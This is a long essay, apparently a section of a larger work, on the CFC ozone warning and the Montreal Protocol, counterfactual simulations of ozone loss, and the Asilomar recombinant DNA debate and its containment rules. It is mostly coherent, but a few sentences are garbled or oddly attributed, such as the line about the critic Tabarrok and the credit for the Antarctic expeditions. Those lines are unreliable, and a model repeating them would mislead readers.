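In 1974 two chemists warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would thin the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Over the next two decades governments restricted those gases and then banned most of them. Part of the damage happened anyway, so scientists have been able to watch it grow, level off and begin to shrink.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

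Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where sunlight continually makes it and breaks it apart. Scientists measure the amount overhead in Dobson units. One hundred units would form a layer one millimetre deep at standard temperature and pressure (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration [NOAA], 2026). A typical column holds about 300 units.

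Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they do not burn, poison people or react with much else. That stability is also what lets them reach the stratosphere. They barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and nothing in the lower air breaks them down. Winds carry them upward over several years until they are above much of the ozone, where they meet ultraviolet light of a kind that never reaches the ground. This light knocks a chlorine atom off the molecule, and the atom begins a cycle of two reactions:

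1. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
2. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, and the two oxygens pair off: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

One chlorine atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, because it is released after each cycle of reactions and can start again. However, it spends most of its time bound in other compounds, mainly hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone, so early calculations predicted that the layer would thin slowly.

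The chemistry is much faster over Antarctica. In winter a ring of wind called the polar vortex isolates the air there, and thin clouds form in the stratosphere at about −78°C. The two inactive compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which the first spring sunlight splits into atoms. The low sun produces few loose oxygen atoms for the second reaction, but so much chlorine monoxide is present that its molecules combine in pairs, and sunlight breaks up the pairs and frees the chlorine. Within weeks most of the ozone at that height is gone. The ozone returns when the vortex breaks up and air flows in from outside.

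### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found a CFC in the air all across the Atlantic and saw no hazard in it. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas would end up. In a 1974 paper in Nature, they estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and that concentrations could reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time. Chlorine from the CFCs would then attack ozone.

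DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, replied that the threat to ozone was a hypothesis and that nobody had measured any loss. This was a fair description of the evidence in 1975. The company asked for time to do more research and promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. But CFCs released in the meantime would stay in the air for decades, so waiting for proof of harm meant accepting much more harm afterwards.

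American shoppers began to avoid CFC sprays before any law restricted them. The United States banned most of them in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans. Spray cans had accounted for about half of American CFC use, so world production fell for a while. It rose again in the 1980s as demand grew for refrigeration, foam and solvents for cleaning electronics.

Forecasts of ozone loss became less alarming in the early 1980s. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the world's ozone. It raised the estimate to about 16% in 1979, then cut it to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984, as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. At the start of 1985, people could reasonably have thought the warning was turning into a false alarm.

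In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that average October ozone over Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to around 200. No model had predicted this, because none included chemical reactions on cloud particles. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

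Scientists first proposed several explanations for the Antarctic ozone hole, including changes in the winds and the sun's output. According to AAPG, the American petroleum geologists' association, expeditions to Antarctica led by Susan Solomon in 1986 and 1987 showed that reactions on polar clouds caused the hole. In September 1987, a research aircraft flew from Chile into the polar vortex and found that ozone dropped almost exactly where chlorine monoxide rose.

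Diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the aircraft team had announced its results. This was precaution in the strict sense, because governments acted while the cause of the hole was still in dispute. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which would have slowed the build-up of chlorine but not stopped it. In 1988, after an international panel found that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 replaced the treaty's cut with a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund paid for their conversion.

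By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The Montreal Protocol's latest amendment, adopted in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and their first substitutes. These gases do not deplete ozone, but they warm the climate. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) estimates that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. Of the protocol's 198 parties, 176 have ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

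### Running the same atmosphere twice

Scientists use simulations to estimate what controls on CFCs prevented, because nobody can observe a planet that kept using them. In a "world avoided" study, they first run a computer model of the atmosphere with the CFC levels that actually occurred. If the simulated ozone matches the measurements, they run the model again with the levels they would expect without controls. The difference in ozone between the two runs is the estimated effect of the controls.

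Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, used a NASA model that calculates chemistry, sunlight and winds together, so ozone loss can change the temperature, which can in turn change the chemistry. They let ozone-depleting substances grow by 3% a year. Simulated ozone was 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. The Antarctic hole lasted all year. In the 2050s the air over the tropics became cold enough for the ozone-destroying chemistry seen at the poles to start there, and ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere fell almost to zero within about five years. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

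These results depend above all on the assumed growth in emissions. The 3% rate was about half that of the early 1970s, so it was not extreme, but small differences in the growth rate compound over a long period. The table shows what multiple of their 1987 level annual emissions would reach if they grew steadily from that year.

| Annual growth | 2013 | 2065 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
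| 3% | 2.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 45 |

Even with no growth, CFC concentrations would have risen for decades, because factories were releasing CFCs much faster than sunlight destroyed them. The projection of serious ozone loss therefore does not depend on the assumed 3% growth, though the projection of a two-thirds loss by 2065 does.

The simulation also assumes, implausibly, that nobody reacts for three-quarters of a century while sunlight grows steadily more dangerous. Without the 1987 treaty, governments would probably have agreed to something later, after more damage. The 67% is best read as what would happen to the atmosphere if people never responded, and it overstates the difference between signing in 1987 and signing in, say, 2000. Political responses are much harder to forecast than chemistry. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not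 expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

A simulation's result also depends on which response it removes. In a 2007 study of the Montreal Protocol's effect on the climate, Guus Velders and colleagues distinguished a world without the treaty from a world without Molina and Rowland's warning. In the second world, governments do not ban spray cans and shoppers do not avoid them, so emissions start growing faster in the 1970s. Most world-avoided studies remove only the treaty, so they leave out some of what the warning achieved.

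*It's official*, a blog review of Newman's paper, pointed out two omissions. The model did not include ocean warming from the extra CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, or the effect of the extra ultraviolet light on the chemistry of the lower atmosphere. Rolando Garcia and two colleagues addressed the first omission in 2012, using a different American model that simulated the ocean. In their simulation, ozone still collapsed worldwide by the middle of the century. They also found that the kind of chemistry that destroys ozone over the poles sped up the collapse but was not necessary for it. Because the two models were built separately and agree, a programming error is an unlikely explanation, but both teams assumed that emissions would keep growing.

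Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, avoided most of the problem by stopping at 2013, only 26 years after the treaty, which gave the assumed growth less time to compound. They used the same recorded winds and temperatures in both runs, so the two differed only in their chemistry. Without the treaty, the unusually cold Arctic winter of 2011 would have produced a deep ozone hole in the north, with less than 120 Dobson units in places. By 2013 the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger. The loss over the northern mid-latitudes, where much of the world's population lives, would have more than doubled, to about 15%.

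Because the study holds the weather fixed, it leaves out a feedback in which extra ozone loss cools the stratosphere and causes further loss. It is still better evidence than the 2065 figure of whether the treaty has prevented anything yet. Chipperfield said in ENN's *Montreal Protocol Leads to Better Ozone* that the world was already past the point at which things would have become noticeably worse without the treaty.

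The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) extends the calculation to illness. Its model uses emissions to estimate ozone levels, then ultraviolet light at each latitude, then disease over each generation's lifetime. In 2020 the agency estimated that the treaty and its amendments would prevent about 443 million skin cancers, 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer and 63 million cataracts among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Many of these people have not been born yet. The deaths equal about 0.5% of the cancer cases, because most skin cancers are of kinds that rarely kill.

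These totals are much less certain than the ozone figures. The EPA's 2015 estimate was 283 million cancers, and a later revision of the model raised it by more than half. The agency also assumes that people will keep spending as much time in the sun as before. In 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the US interior secretary, preferred hats, sunglasses and sun cream to a treaty. These measures would not have protected crops or plankton, but people in a world with a failing ozone layer would certainly have covered up more, so there would have been fewer extra cancers than the model implies. A 2013 study by Arjan van Dijk and colleagues, which looked less far ahead, estimated that by 2030 the treaty would be preventing about two million skin cancers a year worldwide.

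### Evidence of recovery

If CFCs caused the damage, ozone should recover as they decline, but slowly, because they last so long. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. The latest full UN assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

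The last two Antarctic seasons show why a single year proves little. The World Meteorological Organization's annual bulletin, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, covering an average of about 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. Chlorine levels barely changed between the two years, but the weather differed. NOAA found that the waves of air that usually disturb the polar vortex were weak in August and September 2026, so a larger area stayed cold enough for the clouds to form.

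Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. The Ozone Secretariat adds that ozone inside the hole did not fall as low as in the most depleted years of the early 2000s. Someone judging by a single year could have declared the problem nearly solved in 2025 or the treaty a failure in 2026. Steinbrecht (2026) reports that, by contrast, ozone over much of the northern hemisphere in 2025 was up to 30 Dobson units below the 1998–2008 average, again because of the weather.

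In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) separated the recovery from this noise with a method that climate scientists use to tell human-caused warming from natural variation. Falling CFC levels, rising greenhouse gases and ordinary weather can all increase ozone over Antarctica, but at different heights and in different months. Greenhouse gases, for example, cool the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone there. The team simulated each influence separately to obtain its pattern, or fingerprint, and looked for those patterns in satellite measurements.

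The observed changes matched the pattern expected from a decline in ozone-depleting substances. In *Detection and attribution in stratospheric ozone recovery*, Wang reports 95% confidence that natural variation alone did not produce the changes. According to MIT News, earlier studies had found signs of recovery, but this was the first to show with high statistical confidence that the reduction in these substances was its main cause. The 95% refers only to the chance that natural variation produced the match, and the method still relies on models to predict the pattern each cause would produce. However, a wrong model would be unlikely to match the measurements at so many heights and months by chance.

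Violations of the treaty have provided a further check. In 2018 scientists at NOAA reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main banned gases, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other teams traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

The treaty still exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that such use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that both assumptions were wrong. According to MIT, ozone would return to its 1980 level in 2073 at the leakage rate they now estimate, compared with 2066 at 0.5%. Forecasts of recovery have been pushed back before. Live Science's *Climate Success Story* reported Newman's projection that ozone would return to its 1980 level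 by 2032.

### Claims that the danger was invented

The backlash was strongest in the United States in the early 1990s, as the ban on CFCs approached. Dixy Lee Ray, a former governor of Washington State, argued in her book *Trashing the Planet* (1990) that volcanoes put far more chlorine into the air than CFCs did, and the radio host Rush Limbaugh repeated the point to a much larger audience. In September 1995 a committee of the House of Representatives held a hearing at which the physicist Fred Singer disputed the scientific consensus. Republican members proposed repealing or delaying the ban, but their bills failed. That October, Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen.

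Several of the sceptics' arguments made claims that scientists could check.

CFCs can rise into the stratosphere even though they are heavier than air, because winds mix the air far more quickly than gravity can separate it. In 1975, instruments carried by balloons found CFCs in the stratosphere. Their concentration fell with height, as expected if sunlight was destroying them.

Natural sources supplied about a sixth of the chlorine in the stratosphere when levels peaked. Volcanoes and sea spray release huge amounts of chlorine, but in forms that dissolve in water, so rain removes nearly all of it before it gets that high. Satellites also found hydrogen fluoride in the stratosphere, in the amounts expected from the breakdown of CFCs. Sulphur particles from volcanic eruptions help chlorine from CFCs destroy ozone, and AAPG notes that eruptions have occasionally interrupted the ozone layer's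 recovery.

Spring ozone over Halley Bay, Antarctica, fell by a third between 1956 and the mid-1980s, from around 300 Dobson units. Sceptics claimed that the hole had always been there, citing the British physicist Gordon Dobson, who was surprised in 1956 by how little ozone there was. However, he was comparing Halley Bay with the Arctic.

DuPont's basic patents on CFCs expired in the 1940s, and the company fought controls for more than a decade after 1974, so the loss of its patents does not explain why it later backed a ban. Once it had decided that a ban was coming, it expected to profit from substitutes. That helps explain why it changed sides, but it does not explain where the evidence of ozone depletion came from.

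The critics had better grounds for saying that some people exaggerated. In February 1992 NASA scientists announced record levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic and said that an ozone hole might open over populated parts of the north that spring. Time put the story on its cover. The Arctic then warmed early and no hole formed, and the announcement became a standard example of scientists crying wolf. Widespread reports also claimed that ultraviolet light was blinding sheep in southern Chile, but American eye specialists examined the animals and found an ordinary infection. The Arctic warning was a false alarm for 1992, but such a hole was a real possibility, since Chipperfield's simulation produces one in the cold winter of 2011 if the treaty is removed.

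In 2022 the American conservative commentator Matt Walsh asked on Twitter whether people remembered being told for years to panic about the hole in the ozone layer, until everyone suddenly stopped talking about it. News coverage had indeed dwindled, because governments had banned the chemicals and the damage had stopped growing. But the hole was still opening every spring, and researchers were still measuring it. The critic Tabarrok answered had drawn a similar conclusion, and ozone depletion still appears on published lists of false alarms.

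Unlike the usual dismissal of Y2K, Walsh's remark concerned a problem that could still be observed. Little was left to see of Y2K after 1 January 2000, but anyone who looked up the ozone measurements could find a hole about the size of a continent, even though newspapers gave it little coverage.

### Why the evidence is better than for Y2K

The harm from ozone depletion was partly averted, because the response came too late to prevent the hole but early enough to prevent much greater harm. Measurements cover the years when CFC levels rose, levelled off and began to fall, and ozone levels have responded with about the delay that the chemistry implies. There is no comparable record for Y2K, because that problem was tied to a single date.

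Chlorine reacts with ozone in a laboratory as it does over Antarctica, so chemists could measure the speed of each reaction and put it into a model. A Y2K clock test, by contrast, showed how one system would fail, but not how thousands of others would or how quickly their owners would cope. The ozone calculation depends on human behavior mainly through how much CFC people would have gone on releasing and how they would have behaved in the sun.

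Quiggin could compare countries that prepared for Y2K with countries that did not, but no such comparison is possible for ozone, because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere within a year or two of their release. Estimates of what would have happened without the treaty therefore rely on computer models, which skeptics can reject. But the Antarctic hole appeared in the real atmosphere before the treaty took effect, and the models of the time had predicted too little damage.

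The cost is also better documented, though not settled. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that by 2060 the treaty's benefits to fisheries, farming and materials would be nearly twice its worldwide cost, without putting a value on the lives saved. That estimate depends on the same assumptions about uncontrolled emissions as the other mid-century forecasts.

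## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974, four weeks after Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs, eleven American molecular biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with a new technique for joining genes from different species. The technique had harmed nobody, and nobody has since traced any harm to public health to it. Laboratories later dropped most of the precautions that followed, which provides evidence of what happens without them. The earlier cases lack such evidence because nobody undid the Y2K repairs or brought back CFCs.

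### Gene splicing and the fear of escape

Bacteria carry some of their genes on plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves and can pass from one bacterium to another. To splice in a foreign gene, a biologist cuts the ring open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at a particular short sequence. The enzyme EcoRI, which a doctoral student in San Francisco isolated in 1972, cuts the two strands at slightly different points and leaves short single-stranded ends. It leaves matching ends on DNA from any species, so the foreign piece fits into the gap and a second enzyme seals the joins. The biologist then puts the ring into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides.

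In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used this method to combine genes for resistance to two antibiotics in *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), the standard laboratory bacterium. With John Morrow, a graduate student at Stanford University, they then inserted toad DNA into the bacterium. Yi (2025) argues in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Morrow's experiment sharpened the conflict between safety and commercial promise.

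The worry began earlier, with Janet Mertz, another student in the same laboratory. In 1971 the laboratory's head, Paul Berg, planned to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Mertz wanted to know whether the viral DNA would multiply in *E. coli*, and she described the plan at a workshop in New York State. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who taught there, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the *E. coli* part of the work.

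For the fear to come true, several things had to happen in turn. Someone had to swallow the altered bacterium or carry it out of the laboratory. It then had to survive in the gut, or pass its plasmid to another bacterium that could. The foreign gene had to work there, or the viral DNA had to get out of the bacterium and into human cells. Finally, the result had to cause disease and spread to other people. In 1974 nobody had measured how likely most of these steps were.

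There was already some reassuring evidence about SV40. In the 1950s it had contaminated batches of polio vaccine that several million people received. Scientists who met in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, found no sign of a change in cancer rates among the recipients, but agreed that a more thorough search was needed.

Other laboratory dangers were well established. Many molecular biologists had trained as chemists and had little experience handling germs. They still moved cultures by sucking on a glass tube with a cotton plug in the mouth end. One building at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, was dedicated to scientists who had died of infections caught at work.

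### The 1974 letter and the conference

After hearing about Boyer and Cohen's results in 1973, participants at a scientific meeting asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published its answer in *Science* as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists to put off two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins they did not already make. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

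They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and asked NIH to set up experiments that would measure the danger. Scientists around the world observed the pause, although many objected to it.

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to resume the experiments. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, led a session where he proposed the most useful idea, which was to weaken the bacteria so that they would die if they escaped. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described who might sue the scientists if something went wrong, and one suggested that the secretary of labor could end up writing their rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree on rules of their own. The organisers stayed up that night drafting a statement, and the meeting approved it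 shortly before lunch the next day, with four or five people voting against. Those voting against included Cohen and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, although both men had signed the 1974 letter.

The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said most work should go ahead under safeguards that matched the estimated risk. These would be strict at first and change as knowledge improved. A few experiments should wait, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs, those with toxin genes, and those that grew more than 10 litres of bacteria making a harmful product. The organisers added that many of the hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". The later reassuring findings were therefore consistent with the statement.

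### Physical and biological containment

NIH turned the statement into detailed guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, to keep organisms in the laboratory, and a level of biological containment, to make sure any that escaped would die. The table follows the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. K-12 is a strain of *E. coli* that doctors took from a hospital patient in the 1920s and that laboratories have grown ever since.

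| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few more precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Air pressure kept low, so that air flows into the laboratory and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known germs |
| EK1 | The ordinary K-12 strain, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel |
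| EK2 | K-12 altered so that about one cell in 100 million survives outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers have confirmed by feeding it to animals |

The two kinds of containment could partly replace each other. For random fragments of monkey or human DNA, a laboratory could use P4 with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built the best-known EK2 strain and named it χ1776 for the bicentenary of American independence. The strain could not build its cell wall without a chemical that the human gut does not supply, and bile killed it. But a millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so even at a survival rate of one in 100 million, around ten might survive a one-millilitre spill and around 100,000 might survive a 10-litre spill. That is one reason the rules also required physical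 containment and restricted large volumes.

Some critics thought the guidelines too weak. *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records objections from Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who had attended Asilomar, and the ethicist Daniel Callahan. Sinsheimer argued that some organisms were bound to escape and that nobody could then recall them, whereas a government could halt production of a pesticide such as DDT. Callahan said scientists had a duty to do no harm but no duty to do the research, so they should lean towards caution while the hazards were uncertain, an argument that did not depend on the danger being likely.

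In April 1976 the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns on science and public policy, described a school of opinion that supported containment but stressed that the danger was speculative. People who held this view feared that officials would make the guidelines more rigid, and that scientists would quietly stop obeying them as research exposed contradictions in the rules.

### The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts

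Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory in an old biology building. Opponents pointed out that the building was infested with ants. Two Harvard scientists, Ruth Hubbard and George Wald, fought the plan, and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, took up their cause. In July 1976 the city council suspended all P3 and P4 work on recombinant DNA in the city.

The council appointed a board of residents to study the question, including a nurse, a nun and a former mayor who sold heating oil. After months of testimony from both sides, the board unanimously recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards. The council made this law a month later. Vellucci still had doubts, and that spring he asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate whether a "strange, orange-eyed creature" that newspapers had reported in a nearby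 town was connected to recombinant DNA.

Several bills to regulate the research nationally failed in Congress, but local rules lasted. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that these rules helped the biotechnology industry to operate around Boston, which now has the densest cluster of such companies in the world. Rules that residents had accepted may have given companies some assurance that neighbours would not shut them down. But Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies anyway, so the history of one city cannot show how much the rules contributed.

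### Feeding a tumour virus to mice

Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH ran the most direct test of the original fear and published the results in Science in 1979. They used polyoma, a virus that spreads easily among mice and causes tumours in newborn rodents. Mice catch it from a tiny dose and produce antibodies that show up in a blood test, so the researchers could detect even a small amount of virus getting out of the bacteria.

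They first spliced the complete set of polyoma genes into a plasmid and grew it in χ1776. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and none of the mice became infected.

They then put the viral DNA into lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. Lambda carrying one copy of the polyoma genes did not infect mice either. When it carried two copies joined end to end, injections of lambda or its DNA did infect some mice, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself. Polyoma DNA is naturally a ring. The researchers had to cut it open to splice it into lambda, and the virus cannot multiply until the ring closes again. A mouse cell can recover one complete ring from a double copy.

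In a third set of experiments, the team injected newborn hamsters. Live bacteria carrying the plasmid caused no tumours, but some hamsters developed tumours after injections of purified recombinant DNA.

The cancer-causing DNA had therefore stayed intact inside the bacteria. *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments* confirmed this by showing that rat cells began to behave like tumour cells when polyoma DNA taken from χ1776 was added to them. The DNA had failed to move from living bacteria into an animal's cells. The NIH team concluded that polyoma's genes were much less dangerous in *E. coli* than in the virus.

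Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon disputed this in Nature later that year. They stressed the positive results with double copies and purified DNA, and argued that bacteria might carry viral genes into parts of the body, or into species, that the virus did not normally reach. They were right that the experiments, which tested one virus in a few weakened hosts, did not show the risk to be zero. But the infections required injection, which is a poor model of someone swallowing a spilled culture, and mice that ate the bacteria stayed well.

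### Why NIH relaxed the rules

NIH had begun to loosen the guidelines in December 1978, three months before the first polyoma papers appeared, so other evidence must have mattered too. Much of that evidence concerned the K-12 strain. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, infectious disease specialists agreed that inserting foreign DNA would not make K-12 capable of causing an epidemic. A bacterium needs many genes working together to colonize the gut and cause disease, and K-12 had lost some of them during decades in the laboratory.

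Curtiss changed his mind too. In 1974 he had sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions than Berg's committee proposed. By 1977, after trying to establish what K-12 could do, he told NIH that foreign DNA in the standard strains posed no danger to people outside the laboratory.

Biologists also discovered in 1977 that most animal genes contain long interruptions, which animal cells edit out before making a protein. Bacteria cannot make these edits, so a random piece of human DNA would rarely produce a working protein in *E. coli*. Biologists also learned that genes sometimes move between species in nature, which made the laboratory combinations seem less novel.

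After 1978 NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1981 that the early fears of creating dangerous microbes and letting them escape had mostly been ill-founded, but that work on disease-causing organisms still needed strict controls. Berg and Singer (1995) reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and some American high schools taught them. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist, had helped Berg organise Asilomar. She and Berg wrote that people who saw no risk in the 1970s had been right, since scientists had now done millions of experiments without incident.

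This record is better evidence about the risk than a quiet outcome usually is, because few of the original precautions were in force for most of those years. If a million experiments cause no harm, the true rate of harm is probably below three in a million (at 95% confidence). That is good evidence against regular infections, but not against a catastrophe with a one-in-ten-million chance per experiment. The case against a catastrophe has to rest on the findings about K-12 and how genes work.

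For ordinary gene splicing in K-12, the special containment probably prevented little or nothing. It may have prevented some familiar infections, since it made biologists stop sucking cultures into tubes by mouth and taught them to handle germs properly. Germs did escape from laboratories. In 1978 a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, in England, died of smallpox after catching a strain that a laboratory in the building was studying. The long record without accidents is also little evidence about the danger of experiments with toxin genes or dangerous germs, because the strict rules stayed in place for those.

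### Whether Asilomar was an overreaction

Watson came to regard the alarm as needless and regretted helping to start it. His position had shifted quickly. At the 1973 meeting, a Yale scientist said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for progress against cancer, and Watson replied that he could not accept them so easily. He signed the letter the next year. By the second day of Asilomar, he wanted the pause to end without the detailed restrictions under discussion, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

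The meeting had evidence in Watson's favour, though no new discovery had settled the matter. Two British bacteriologists reported experiments in which K-12 seldom passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson says the plasmid working group also made calculations about such risks, but the debate moved too fast for people to think about them properly.

The restrictions made work harder for some laboratories. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to use a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British government's centre for research on germ warfare. The team took its materials across the Atlantic, worked there for weeks and found that it had cloned rat insulin by mistake.

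Berg and Singer defended the caution even though they accepted that the danger had not been real. In their view, scientists had acted prudently when they knew little, and this had helped spare them restrictive national laws. They especially valued rules that started strict and loosened as evidence came in. They argued that governments often do worse, either waiting for visible damage before regulating or keeping strict rules after learning that the risk is minimal.

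Fredrickson went further, saying that nobody judging Asilomar should mention that the hazards never appeared or that the research brought great benefits. As the NIH director who issued the guidelines, he had an interest in the verdict. His rule is sound for judging the decision, but the fact that the hazards never appeared is relevant to whether the danger was real.

The pause is easy to defend because it stopped a limited set of experiments for only seven months, while people who knew little about the hazards met to discuss them. The later years are harder to justify, since NIH took about eighteen months after the Falmouth meeting to relax rules based partly on a fear that participants there had rejected. Watson's complaint is strongest against that delay.

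Other critics thought the scientists' concerns had been too narrow. Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge residents' board, argued in his history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the organisers had reduced a broad social question to a technical one about containment, which they could settle among themselves. In an open letter circulated during the conference, the activist group Science for the People argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Senator Edward Kennedy complained afterwards that scientists had been making public policy in private.

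Berg and Singer replied that they had deliberately left out ethics, because time was short and uses such as altering human genes were speculative. But people were already debating those uses. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, one of several histories published for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025, says that talk of "human genetic engineering" was common in the press by the early 1970s. Another, *A Controversy On Tape*, lists the ethics of moving genes between species among the open questions of the time. Scientists also had a reason to keep the agenda narrow. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg's later admission that researchers had feared a public debate would lead to crippling restrictions.

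The omission of biological weapons looks most serious in retrospect. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against these weapons and could have explained the threat. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the international treaty banning them took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. The Soviet Union belonged to the treaty but secretly expanded its weapons programme. Defectors later revealed that its scientists had used genetic methods to make plague and anthrax bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which is close to what the 1974 letter had asked scientists not to do. No known epidemic resulted, but containment rules protect against accidents and do not stop laboratories from making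 dangerous organisms deliberately.

### The warning about mirror-image bacteria

Scientists have often used Asilomar as a precedent. In 2015 a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of the 1975 meeting, called for a halt to attempts to start pregnancies with gene-edited human embryos. *Trust in Science* observes that they linked their appeal directly to Asilomar, which many people regard as a success. The voluntary approach worked less well this time, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited.

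In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in Science about hypothetical organisms called mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect such a bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. The group feared that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies.

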